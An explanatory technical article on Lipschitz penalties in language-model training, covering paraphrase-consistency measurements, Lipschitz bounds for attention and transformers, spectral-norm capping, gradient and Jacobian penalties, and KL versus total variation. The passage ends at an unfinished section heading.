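# Lipschitz Regularisation of Training Losses for Consistent Model Reasoning

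## What a Lipschitz penalty is and why language models might need one

A Lipschitz penalty is a term added to the loss that a neural network is trained to minimise. The term grows when a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, so training favours networks whose outputs vary smoothly. It is named after the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change. Much of the earlier work was on image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for people to see. Language models have a similar weakness, because rewording a question can change their answer.

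### From tokens to a reasoning trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) puts the vocabulary of a small academic model at about 32,000 tokens and that of the largest 2025 models at 100,000 to 200,000. The model uses a lookup table to replace each token with an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the small model and 16,000 to 20,000 in the large ones. A stack of layers transforms these vectors and mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The model uses the last vector to score every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

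Text is discrete, with no word halfway between "three" and "four", but embeddings are continuous, so a researcher can shift one by as little as they like. Both facts matter when defining a "small change in the input".

A training loss is a single number that measures how badly a model does on its training data. For next-token prediction it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, summed over all positions. A correct token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, often billions of them, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. A developer who wants consistency as well as accuracy can add a second term to the loss.

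Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in full. The problem asks how far from the first city two cyclists meet if they set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour. In the trace, the model adds the speeds, divides 45 by 30 to get an hour and a half, and multiplies by 18 to get 27 miles. It then checks that the other cyclist's 18 miles bring the total to 45. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference between two traces can lead to more differences later.

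### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y| for all x and y.

The Lipschitz constant of f(x) = 3x is 3. For sin x it is 1, because the slope of the sine curve never exceeds 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, since it keeps getting steeper, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. A local Lipschitz constant only has to hold in a small region around a given point, and x² has one at every point.

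A language model's output is a probability distribution, so the vertical bars on the left have to become a distance between distributions. Two measures recur in this field:

- Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the sum of P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i. Its unit is the nat, and it is not symmetric.

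Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one wording of a question and 0.6 for another, and gives "no" the rest. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.23 nats in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

### The objective and what it leaves open

The general form of training with a Lipschitz penalty is:

total loss = task loss + λ × average over training pairs (x, x′) of [ D(f(x), f(x′)) / d(x, x′) ]

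Here the task loss is the ordinary training loss, D is the output distance, d is the input distance, and a training pair is two inputs on which the model should behave alike. The weight λ sets the strength of the second term. If two pairs each have a total variation of 0.3 between their outputs, but the inputs are 0.1 apart in the first pair and 0.6 apart in the second, the ratios D/d are 3 and 0.5. The same change in output is therefore penalised six times as heavily in the first pair, where the inputs are closer. Most methods used for language models penalise D alone, without dividing by d, as in the general formula of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026).

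In *CLIP*, Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on an objective of this form, but used the largest ratio among the pairs instead of the average. The largest ratio over all possible pairs is the Lipschitz constant, which no known algorithm computes efficiently for large networks. They therefore used a finite set of pairs and adjusted each pair during training to increase its ratio.

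Their analysis also shows that, at the optimum, increasing λ never raises the Lipschitz constant and never lowers the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the smoothest network that fits the data perfectly, if one exists. As λ grows without limit, the network approaches a constant function, which gives the same output for every input.

Training a model only for consistency can reduce it to a constant function, which is perfectly consistent but useless. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When the training loss contained only a consistency term over paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image, and accuracy fell to chance. Restoring a task loss that rewards the correct answer fixed the problem.

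*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a gentler version of the penalty, which applies only where the ratio exceeds a chosen bound L. A higher λ should lead to fewer violations, though it may reduce accuracy, especially on unaltered inputs. A penalty of zero shows only that the bound holds for the pairs in the training sample, and the paper claims no guarantee beyond them.

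To use the formula, the developer must choose the pairs, the input distance and the output distance. The pairs might be paraphrases, slightly shifted embeddings, blends of two inputs, or a prompt with and without an irrelevant cue. The input distance is hard to define for text. Changing "three" to "four" in an arithmetic problem alters one word and changes the right answer, while a thorough paraphrase may alter nearly every word without changing the answer. Total variation or KL divergence works as the output distance for a single next-token distribution, but there is no such obvious measure for a trace of several hundred tokens.

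### How much wording changes the answer now

Whether language models need a Lipschitz penalty depends on how inconsistent they are without one. Li and colleagues measured this inconsistency in a study of post-training, the stage that turns a raw next-token predictor (the base model) into a usable reasoning model. Their test set was 100 competition mathematics problems, 60 from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and 40 from the easier 2023 AMC, each in three English paraphrases. Every model answered every paraphrase 16 times. A paraphrase counts as solved if at least one of the 16 answers is right. A problem is "fragile" if the model solves at least one of its paraphrases but not all three.

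| Model | Stage | Solved on at least one paraphrase | Solved on all three | Fragile share of solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 53% | 26% | 51% |
| | Fine-tuned | 75% | 58% | 23% |
| | Endpoint | 89% | 84% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 55% | 33% | 40% |
| | Fine-tuned | 81% | 65% | 20% |
| | Endpoint | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| DSMath-7B | Base | 22% | 5% | 77% |
| | Fine-tuned | 46% | 21% | 54% |
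| | Endpoint | 45% | 20% | 56% |

The "fine-tuned" rows are models that Li and colleagues trained on worked solutions, and the endpoints are the developers' own releases. Qwen3's developers trained theirs to match the next-token probabilities of larger models. DeepSeek-Math-7B (DSMath-7B) went through reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, and its endpoint is no less fragile than the fine-tuned version. None of these training methods, as the paper describes them, includes a consistency term. Ordinary post-training without such a term took Qwen3-4B from 51% to 6%, which is probably the best argument that a special penalty is unnecessary.

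The argument is weaker than it looks because part of the fragility is sampling luck. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 5% of attempts, whatever the wording. A batch of 16 attempts then contains a right answer about 56% of the time, and about 81% of the problems solved in at least one of three batches would count as fragile, even though wording had no effect. As a control, Li and colleagues split 48 answers to the original wording into three batches of 16 and found the same pattern across stages. Single-attempt accuracy on the original problems rose from 10.5% to 68.4% for Qwen3-4B between base and endpoint, but only from 1.1% to 9.7% for DSMath-7B, so much of the difference between the two families may be a difference in accuracy. The scoring is also lenient because one success in 16 attempts is enough, so a user who asks once could see more inconsistency than the reported 6%.

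A more reassuring result for frontier models comes from a much smaller sample. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five leading models of spring 2026 ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings, and asked for a binary verdict. Each model gave both wordings the same verdict for at least nine of the ten scenarios, whether its reasoning mode was on or off. Qwen3.5-397B did so for all ten scenarios in both modes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for ten without reasoning and nine with it, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for nine in both modes. Madur concludes that these models are highly robust to paraphrase.

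Ten pairs are too few to give that conclusion much support. One flipped verdict changes the score by ten points, and Madur puts the uncertainty at roughly 20 points either way. Even if all ten pairs matched, the true flip rate could still be about one in four. Verdicts also have little room to differ when there are only two options, and many scenarios in the wider test set are textbook cases that very likely appeared in the models' training data. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found similar consistency in both models' answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu, which kept their meaning across five reformulations of each question.

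Larger studies find much more variation, mostly in smaller or older models. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of wording from random variation in sampling. Four models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording added significantly to the disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In their main experiment, with more than twenty models, the median model's success depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions and about 20% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Switching on a model's reasoning did not always help.

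Average scores hide most of this inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 13 models, found that paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by no more than five points. Yet on TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy for the original wording and for the majority answer across paraphrases only because gains and losses cancelled out, and its grade (right, wrong or not attempted) changed on 23% of the questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no reliable shift in the overall rate of a behaviour across 262 reworded prompts, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence about whether individual answers flipped. A penalty on pairs acts directly on those flips.

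Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, generated about 20 rewordings per problem and measured how often a model gets all of them right. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 93.4% on GSM8K in the usual wording, 99.2% if it needs to get only one version right, and 38.2% if it must get them all right. The last figure may be too low, because a language model judged whether each rewording kept the original answer, with no human check. In the paper's example, Phi-4 correctly adds up the thickness of four books in the original and three rewordings, but says a fourth rewording doesn't give enough information. The paper prints only part of that fourth rewording, and that part contains questions but no thicknesses, so the rewording may be at fault.

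These figures count a flip between two nearly identical sentences the same as a flip after a complete rewrite, so none of them is a Lipschitz constant. The closest thing to a distance is a side result from Thakur and colleagues, who sorted rewordings by how much they changed a problem's length. Models lost the fewest correct answers when the length stayed the same, and lost more as the text got shorter or longer.

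## How sensitive a language model is: global and local Lipschitz constants

Counting flipped answers shows how often rewording changes a model's output, but not how small a change in the input is enough to flip an answer. A Lipschitz constant would provide that information. Most of the theory concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and deals with small shifts in embeddings rather than changes in wording.

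The global constant depends on where the network is steepest across all inputs, while a local constant describes only the area around one input. Suppose a network has a local constant of 3 at every sentence people write, but 3,000 at some arrangement of vectors that corresponds to no text. Its global constant is then at least 3,000, even though the steep region would never affect a user.

### Multiplying through the layers

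The exact global constant is too hard to compute, so researchers calculate an upper bound by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. If two consecutive layers each stretch a shift by a factor of at most 2, together they stretch it by a factor of at most 4. For twelve such layers, the bound is 2¹² = 4,096.

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Other components have known constants too. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1/2 for softmax, where earlier work had used 1.

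The product can be far higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Six such pairs make a twelve-layer network with a bound of 4,096 and a constant of 1. Real layers don't cancel this neatly, but the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most.

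Transformers pose a further difficulty because they add the output of each block of layers to its input, giving x + block(x). *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that a block of slope 1 can then double a shift, since the block might copy its input. Twelve such blocks can multiply a shift by 4,096, although none has a slope above 1.

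### Why attention has no global constant

In attention, each token takes in information from the others through a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. In a text generator, the average includes only tokens up to the current position. The weights come from dot products between vectors, passed through softmax.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, M and −M, and with the learned weights set to 1. The first token's dot products are all zero, so each token gets an attention weight of one third, and the first token's output, the weighted average of the values, is 0. If the first token's value rises slightly above 0, attention shifts from −M to M, and the output rises faster the larger M is. The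 slope at 0 is the variance of the three values plus one third, or (2M² + 1)/3, which is 1 for M = 1, 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. A large enough M therefore makes the slope exceed any proposed constant K.

Limiting the size of the input vectors gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, which depends on that limit. Transformers usually do this with normalisation layers that rescale each vector before attention. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that uses distances between vectors instead of dot products. It has a finite global constant for inputs of any fixed length, though their bound on that constant grows with the length.

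### Longer inputs, larger constants

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for inputs of n tokens whose vectors are no longer than R:

constant ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

Here ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix that scores pairs of tokens, and ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix that transforms the vectors being averaged. If each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in text generators, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Both bounds grow as √n. The square root comes from the extreme case where all n tokens attend to a single token. Moving that token by one unit then moves all n outputs by one unit each, a combined Euclidean distance of √n.

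Castin and colleagues computed the local constant of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) in BERT, an older model for analysing text, and in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. In trained GPT-2, it could grow even faster than √n, probably because longer passages had larger vectors, so R rose with n.

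A reasoning trace can easily lengthen an input from 100 tokens to 10,000, which multiplies the √n bound by 10 and the n^(1/4) trend by about 3.2. The second figure is only a rough guide, because it extends the trend to a hundred times the length of the longest passage measured. Both figures are for one layer. If the constants of twelve layers each grew by a factor of 3.2, their product would grow by a factor of about a million.

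A long input does not always have a large local constant, however. If the input repeats the same vector n times, the constant can be 1 for any n. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that depends on how attention is distributed. By this measure, a model is most sensitive when a token divides its attention equally between two others, which brings one factor in the bound to its maximum of 1/2. The factor falls to about 0.02 when the split is 99 to 1, and it is also small when attention spreads evenly over many tokens. In theory, the new bound can grow faster with n than the one from Castin and colleagues, but it was tighter on the vision transformers tested. Whether it is as tight for language models is an open question. The paper also uses the bound to build a training penalty.

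### Building the limit into the weights

A developer can restrict the Lipschitz constant during training instead of measuring it afterwards. Newhouse and colleagues did this by limiting the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They compared several methods, including spectral normalisation, which scales down the whole matrix, and spectral capping, which lowers only the stretching factors above a chosen limit. If a matrix stretches three directions by 4, 1 and 0.5 and the limit is 2, normalisation halves all three factors, while capping lowers only the 4 to 2. Exact capping is slow, so they approximated it with polynomials.

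The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. Muon, a recent optimiser, keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by (1 − λη) at every step, then strictly limits the spectral norm of the weights. This norm, w, stops growing when w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ, so a decay of 0.1 keeps it at or below 10. AdamW, which is more common, has no such limit on its updates. Across 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon gave better accuracy than AdamW for a given Lipschitz bound.

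The method works well at that scale. Two image classifiers both reached 45% accuracy, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The one with the smaller bound kept its accuracy longer as an attacker altered the images. A 2-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

In a larger test, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. They removed layer normalisation and rescaled the attention scores. They also replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average of x and block(x), because the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 when the block's constant is 1, while the average's constant stays at most 1. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

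| Limit on spectral norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 (soft capping) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard baseline) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model reached little more than half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

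The third model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, suggest that it is much less sensitive than its bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160 in absolute value, so none can have differed by more than 320 between any two of those tokens. For a difference of 320 to give a slope near 10²⁶⁴, the inputs would have to be about 10⁻²⁶² apart, far closer than the arithmetic used in training can represent. The bound assumes that every layer applies its maximum stretch to the same shift, which did not happen on this text.

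Small activations don't prove that the model is smooth, because a function that stays between −160 and 160 can still be very steep over a short distance. Newhouse and colleagues say only that their bounds "may be loose". Limiting the weights had a clearer benefit in training, which stayed stable without layer normalisation, whereas the same design broke down without those limits.

### Two measurements from 2026

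Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, a study of a different question. They trained language models on "impossible languages", English text scrambled, reversed or otherwise altered, either by a fixed rule or at random. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better. When they injected noise into one layer at a time, perplexity rose less in larger models. On shuffled text, the largest effect shrank from 0.03 to 0.004.

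This is only indirect evidence of a smaller slope, since the measure doesn't divide the effect by the size of the noise. The larger models also started with much lower perplexity, which leaves less room for an absolute rise. On randomly shuffled text, perplexity was 3.4 for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 42.7 for GPT-2.

Jia and colleagues also built a "Lipschitz-Optimizer", which clips spectral norms and keeps the weights near their starting values. With it, Llama 3.2-3B made as much progress in 200 training steps as it otherwise did in 500. They report perplexities on six altered languages that were 4% to 7% lower than with the ordinary optimiser. The new optimiser may mainly speed up training, because elsewhere in the paper the same model reaches a perplexity of 4.18 on fully reversed text with the ordinary optimiser, compared with 4.81 for the new one. The comparison also lacks a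 run of the new optimiser on unaltered English, so it doesn't establish that the method helps with altered text in particular.

The method also lacks a usable guarantee. Jia and colleagues give no Lipschitz bound for the trained model, and their general formula multiplies the constants of linear layers and activation functions but leaves out attention. The doubling example contradicts their argument that adding a block's output to its input can't raise the constant above this product.

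### A safety proposal that assumes a Lipschitz condition

Some proposals for supervising AI depend on a constant of this kind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one model carries out a long task step by step while another looks for a mistake, so people need to judge only the disputed step. Human judgement is variable, and tiny errors in predicting it could add up over thousands of steps. The main theorem therefore assumes that the task is K-Lipschitz in the judge, meaning that if the judge's probability of answering "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question, the probability that the final result is "yes" shifts by less than K·δ. For a task of T steps, K is at most proportional to T. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. Newhouse and colleagues list this protocol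 among the possible uses of Lipschitz-bounded networks, but its condition concerns changes in the judge's answers, not in a prompt or its embeddings, so a bound on the network wouldn't by itself satisfy it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use one model instead of two opponents.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) makes a similar assumption about text generation. Its method explores more continuations where the next token is more uncertain. The proof assumes that a small change in the next-token probabilities has a limited effect on the best score the rest of the text can reach. This limit can grow in proportion to the number of tokens remaining, so it is loosest at the start of a long trace.

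### What a guarantee adds

A proven bound covers every input, including untested ones. Suppose a model's top-scoring token leads the next by 4 points, and no score can move more than K times as far as the input. With K = 10, an input shift smaller than 0.2 moves each score by less than 2, so the top token stays on top, even if an attacker chose the shift. With K = 10²⁶⁴, this safe distance falls from 0.2 to 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The safe distance depends on the lead as much as on K. Dividing all the scores by 10 divides both K and the lead by 10, so the safe distance stays the same.

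Penalising a model's sensitivity on sampled pairs of inputs does not guarantee an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The largest ratio of output change to input change among those pairs is only a lower bound. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but for a language model accurate enough to be useful, the gap between the two bounds can be very large.

An important advantage of sampled pairs for text is that they can include paraphrases with different numbers of tokens. The bounds on attention compare two inputs of the same length, position by position, so even a tight bound of this kind usually wouldn't apply to a paraphrase. A developer can still put the two wordings in a training pair and penalise the difference between the answers.

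## Turning sensitivity into a term of the training loss

Four measures of sensitivity are the change in output between two inputs, the gradient of the loss, the matrix of slopes of every output, and the largest change within a small region. They are easy to compare on the toy model f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, 4x₂).

### Four measures of slope

For a training pair, sensitivity is the ratio D(f(x), f(x′)) / d(x, x′), which gives the slope in a single direction. In the toy model, the ratio is 3 if the two inputs differ only in x₁, 4 if they differ only in x₂, and about 3.5 if they differ equally in both.

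The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each input, and its length is the slope in the steepest direction. For a function with a single output, Luo and colleagues give the Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient length, provided the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the permitted region. If the toy model's loss is simply its first output, 3x₁, the gradient is (3, 0) and its length is 3. The steeper second output plays no part. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace this kind of penalty to work by Drucker and Le Cun in 1992 and write it as:

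total loss = task loss + λ · ‖∇ₓ task loss‖²

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and the double bars denote length.

The Jacobian is the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each input. In the toy model it has 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its spectral norm, the slope in the steepest direction, is 4. Penalties usually use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 5 here. The Frobenius norm is easier to estimate and never smaller than the spectral norm, so an upper limit on it at a given input also limits the steepest slope there.

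The worst case within a ball is the largest change in output that any shift of length at most ε can cause. In the toy model, the largest change is 4ε, and shifting x₂ alone by ε changes the output by this amount. For a real network, training methods approximate the worst shift by following gradients.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) connects the worst case to the gradient. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so a shift of length δ can raise it by about δ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. Alternatively, the attacker may choose any length v, but v²/(2δ) is subtracted from the gain. The net gain, v‖g‖ − v²/(2δ), reaches its maximum of δ‖g‖²/2 at v = δ‖g‖. A hard limit on the shift therefore leads to a penalty on the gradient's length, and subtracting the quadratic term leads to a penalty on its square. With δ = 0.1, a gradient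 of length 1 adds 0.1 under the hard limit and 0.05 with the quadratic term, while a gradient of length 4 adds 0.4 and 0.8. Squaring concentrates the penalty on the inputs where the loss is steepest. Both formulas ignore curvature, so a small gradient doesn't rule out a sharp rise a little further away.

### The second backward pass

In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes how the loss depends on each weight. A gradient penalty contains the result of a backward pass, so training must differentiate that pass as well. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth.

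Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by using a finite difference. They run one backward pass to find the steepest direction, treat that direction as a constant, and compute the loss again a short step h along it. The squared change in loss divided by h² approximates the squared gradient length, and an ordinary backward pass can differentiate it. On networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

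Training on CIFAR-10 took 5.2 hours with the penalty, 12.1 hours with adversarial training, which took seven steps per image to search for a harmful shift, and 2.1 hours with neither. Under the largest attack, the error was 58.7% with the penalty, 46.0% with adversarial training and 98.9% with neither. On unaltered images, the error was 9.0% with the penalty, 16.3% with adversarial training and 4.4% with neither.

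Computing an exact Jacobian takes a backward pass for every output, which is impractical for a language model with 100,000 possible next tokens. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use random projection instead. In the toy model, this means multiplying the outputs by random numbers v₁ and v₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and adding the results. The sum has gradient (3v₁, 4v₂), whose squared length, 9v₁² + 16v₂², averages 25, the square of the Frobenius norm. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, they found a negligible difference between one projection, three projections and the exact calculation. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) applies the random numbers to the inputs instead, so estimating the norm takes only a forward pass, although training on the estimate still takes a backward pass.

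| Penalty | Value in the toy model | Main extra work per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio over a pair | 3 to 4, depending on direction | A forward pass on the second input and a backward pass through it |
| Gradient of the loss | 3, if the loss is the first output | Double backpropagation, or one more ordinary backward pass with a finite difference |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 5 | One backward pass per output, or one per random projection, plus differentiating the result |
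| Worst case within radius ε | 4ε | At least one backward pass to find the shift, then the cost of a pair |

### Average, maximum or excess

The idea of Lipschitz regularisation of the loss dates from 2018. Oberman and Calder studied the theory, and Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, trained image classifiers on the objective:

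average loss + ε · average gradient length + λ · largest gradient length

Only the last term targets the Lipschitz constant. The paper's name for the middle term, "total variation regularisation", comes from image processing and does not refer to the total variation distance between probability distributions. In practice, training uses the largest gradient in the current batch of examples, which underestimates the true maximum.

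Suppose the gradient lengths at four inputs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5. Training can lower their average, which is 2, by reducing the gradient at any of the four inputs, including the three that are already flat. It can lower the maximum, which is 6.5, only by reducing the gradient at the steep input. A penalty on the excess over a threshold of 1 also acts only on the steep input, where the excess is 5.5. If two inputs were steep, the excess penalty would act on both, while a penalty on the maximum would act only on the steeper one.

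Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, an expanded version of Oberman and Calder's paper, report the average term with and without the maximum on CIFAR-10:

| Penalty | Error, unaltered images | Error, attacks up to distance 0.1 | Median distance needed to fool the model | Largest loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
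| None | 4.1% | 54.0% | 0.09 | 85.2 |
| Average | 3.6% | 13.5% | 0.30 | 32.1 |
| Average and maximum | 4.1% | 12.5% | 0.31 | 4.1 |

Adding the maximum made the largest gradient about eight times smaller but barely changed the median distance. It helped more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, cutting the error under attack from 53.8% to 46.8%. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi had reported a median distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 with both terms, but their network also had an extra layer to squash its scores, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

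The theory favours penalising the maximum sensitivity, which is the Lipschitz constant. Finlay, Calder and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the trained function converges to a single limit on realistic inputs as the number of training examples n grows. Their bound on the remaining squared error shrinks as (log n / n)^(1/(m+2)), where m is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, and it doesn't depend on the number of layers. This rate is very slow. With m = 10, halving the bound requires more than 2¹² = 4,096 times as many examples. The proof also requires the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, which nobody can compute for a large network. It needs a modified loss too, because ordinary cross-entropy violates its assumptions.

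Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, applied the excess penalty to pairs of inputs. Earlier researchers had penalised the ratio on random pairs and succeeded only on toy data. Terjék argued that a random pair seldom lies along the steepest direction, so he searched for a steep partner for each input. He tested the method on image generators, which train against a second network that scores how real an image looks. On small images, penalising that network's excess ratio gave a better image-quality score than penalising its excess gradient (12.96 against 15.42; lower is better). At 1,024 × 1,024 resolution, the pair penalty scored 14.65, worse than the 8.69 achieved with the generator's original gradient penalty.

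Terjék also suggests tuning the threshold K by counting how many pairs in each batch exceed it. If nearly all do, K is too low or the penalty too weak. If almost none do, the penalty may be too strong, or the search may be missing the steep pairs.

### The slope of the loss and the slope of the answer

A model's answer probabilities can change between two wordings of a question without changing the loss, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right option. Suppose the first of three options is right, and the model gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one wording and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the other. The loss is 0.36 both times, but the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.1. Such a change can affect what the user reads, as when the probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The two losses are again equal, but the model's preferred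 answer switches from one wrong option to the other.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi explain that, for cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient of the loss is the slope of the scores multiplied by the error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. In the first example the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A loss penalty therefore limits the slope of the scores only in the direction of the error vector, which the paper presents as partial regularisation of the model with much less computation. The error vector also shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right answer, so the penalty becomes close to zero even if the scores are steep.

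Softmax flattens the probabilities in a similar way. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) compared Jacobian penalties on the scores and on the probabilities, using 2,000 images of handwritten digits, and found that penalising the scores worked somewhat better.

In language models, small changes in output tend to come with small changes in loss. Evans and colleagues added slight random shifts to the embeddings of 100 prompts from mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. They measured the total variation of the next-token distribution and the change in the log-likelihood of a fixed continuation, which is the negative of its summed cross-entropy. The log-likelihood changed slowly as total variation grew. But a small change in loss doesn't imply a small change in output, as the three-option examples show, so a developer who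 wants consistent answers has reason to penalise changes in the output directly. This penalty also doesn't require a correct answer, so it works on unlabelled text.

### Why KL needs a squared distance

Suppose rewording a question changes the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The total variation is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.20. The KL divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.097 nats. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

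total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here the right-hand side is 0.22, slightly above the true value of 0.20. If the inputs are 0.5 apart, the slope in total variation is 0.20/0.5 = 0.4.

KL divergence can't simply replace total variation in that ratio, because it shrinks faster as changes get smaller. It is zero when two distributions are equal and never negative, so equality is a minimum, where its slope is zero. Terjék uses this argument to show that any smooth measure of this kind is approximately quadratic for small changes. Halving a small change in the probabilities therefore cuts KL to about a quarter. Total variation has a corner at zero, like the absolute value function, and is only halved. The table follows the same example as the inputs move closer together, with the output changing at a constant rate.

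| Input distance | Second distribution | Total variation | KL | Total variation / distance | KL / distance | KL / distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.097 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 0.025 | (0.69, 0.21, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.00031 | 0.4 | 0.013 | 0.50 |

The model is equally steep in every row, but KL divided by distance falls towards zero as the pairs get closer, so a penalty of that form would have almost no effect on the closest pairs. KL divided by squared distance settles near 0.51. By Pinsker's inequality, the total-variation slope for a pair is at most the square root of half this second ratio, so a low ratio guarantees a low slope. In the first row, the bound is 0.44.

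### Leaving out the distance

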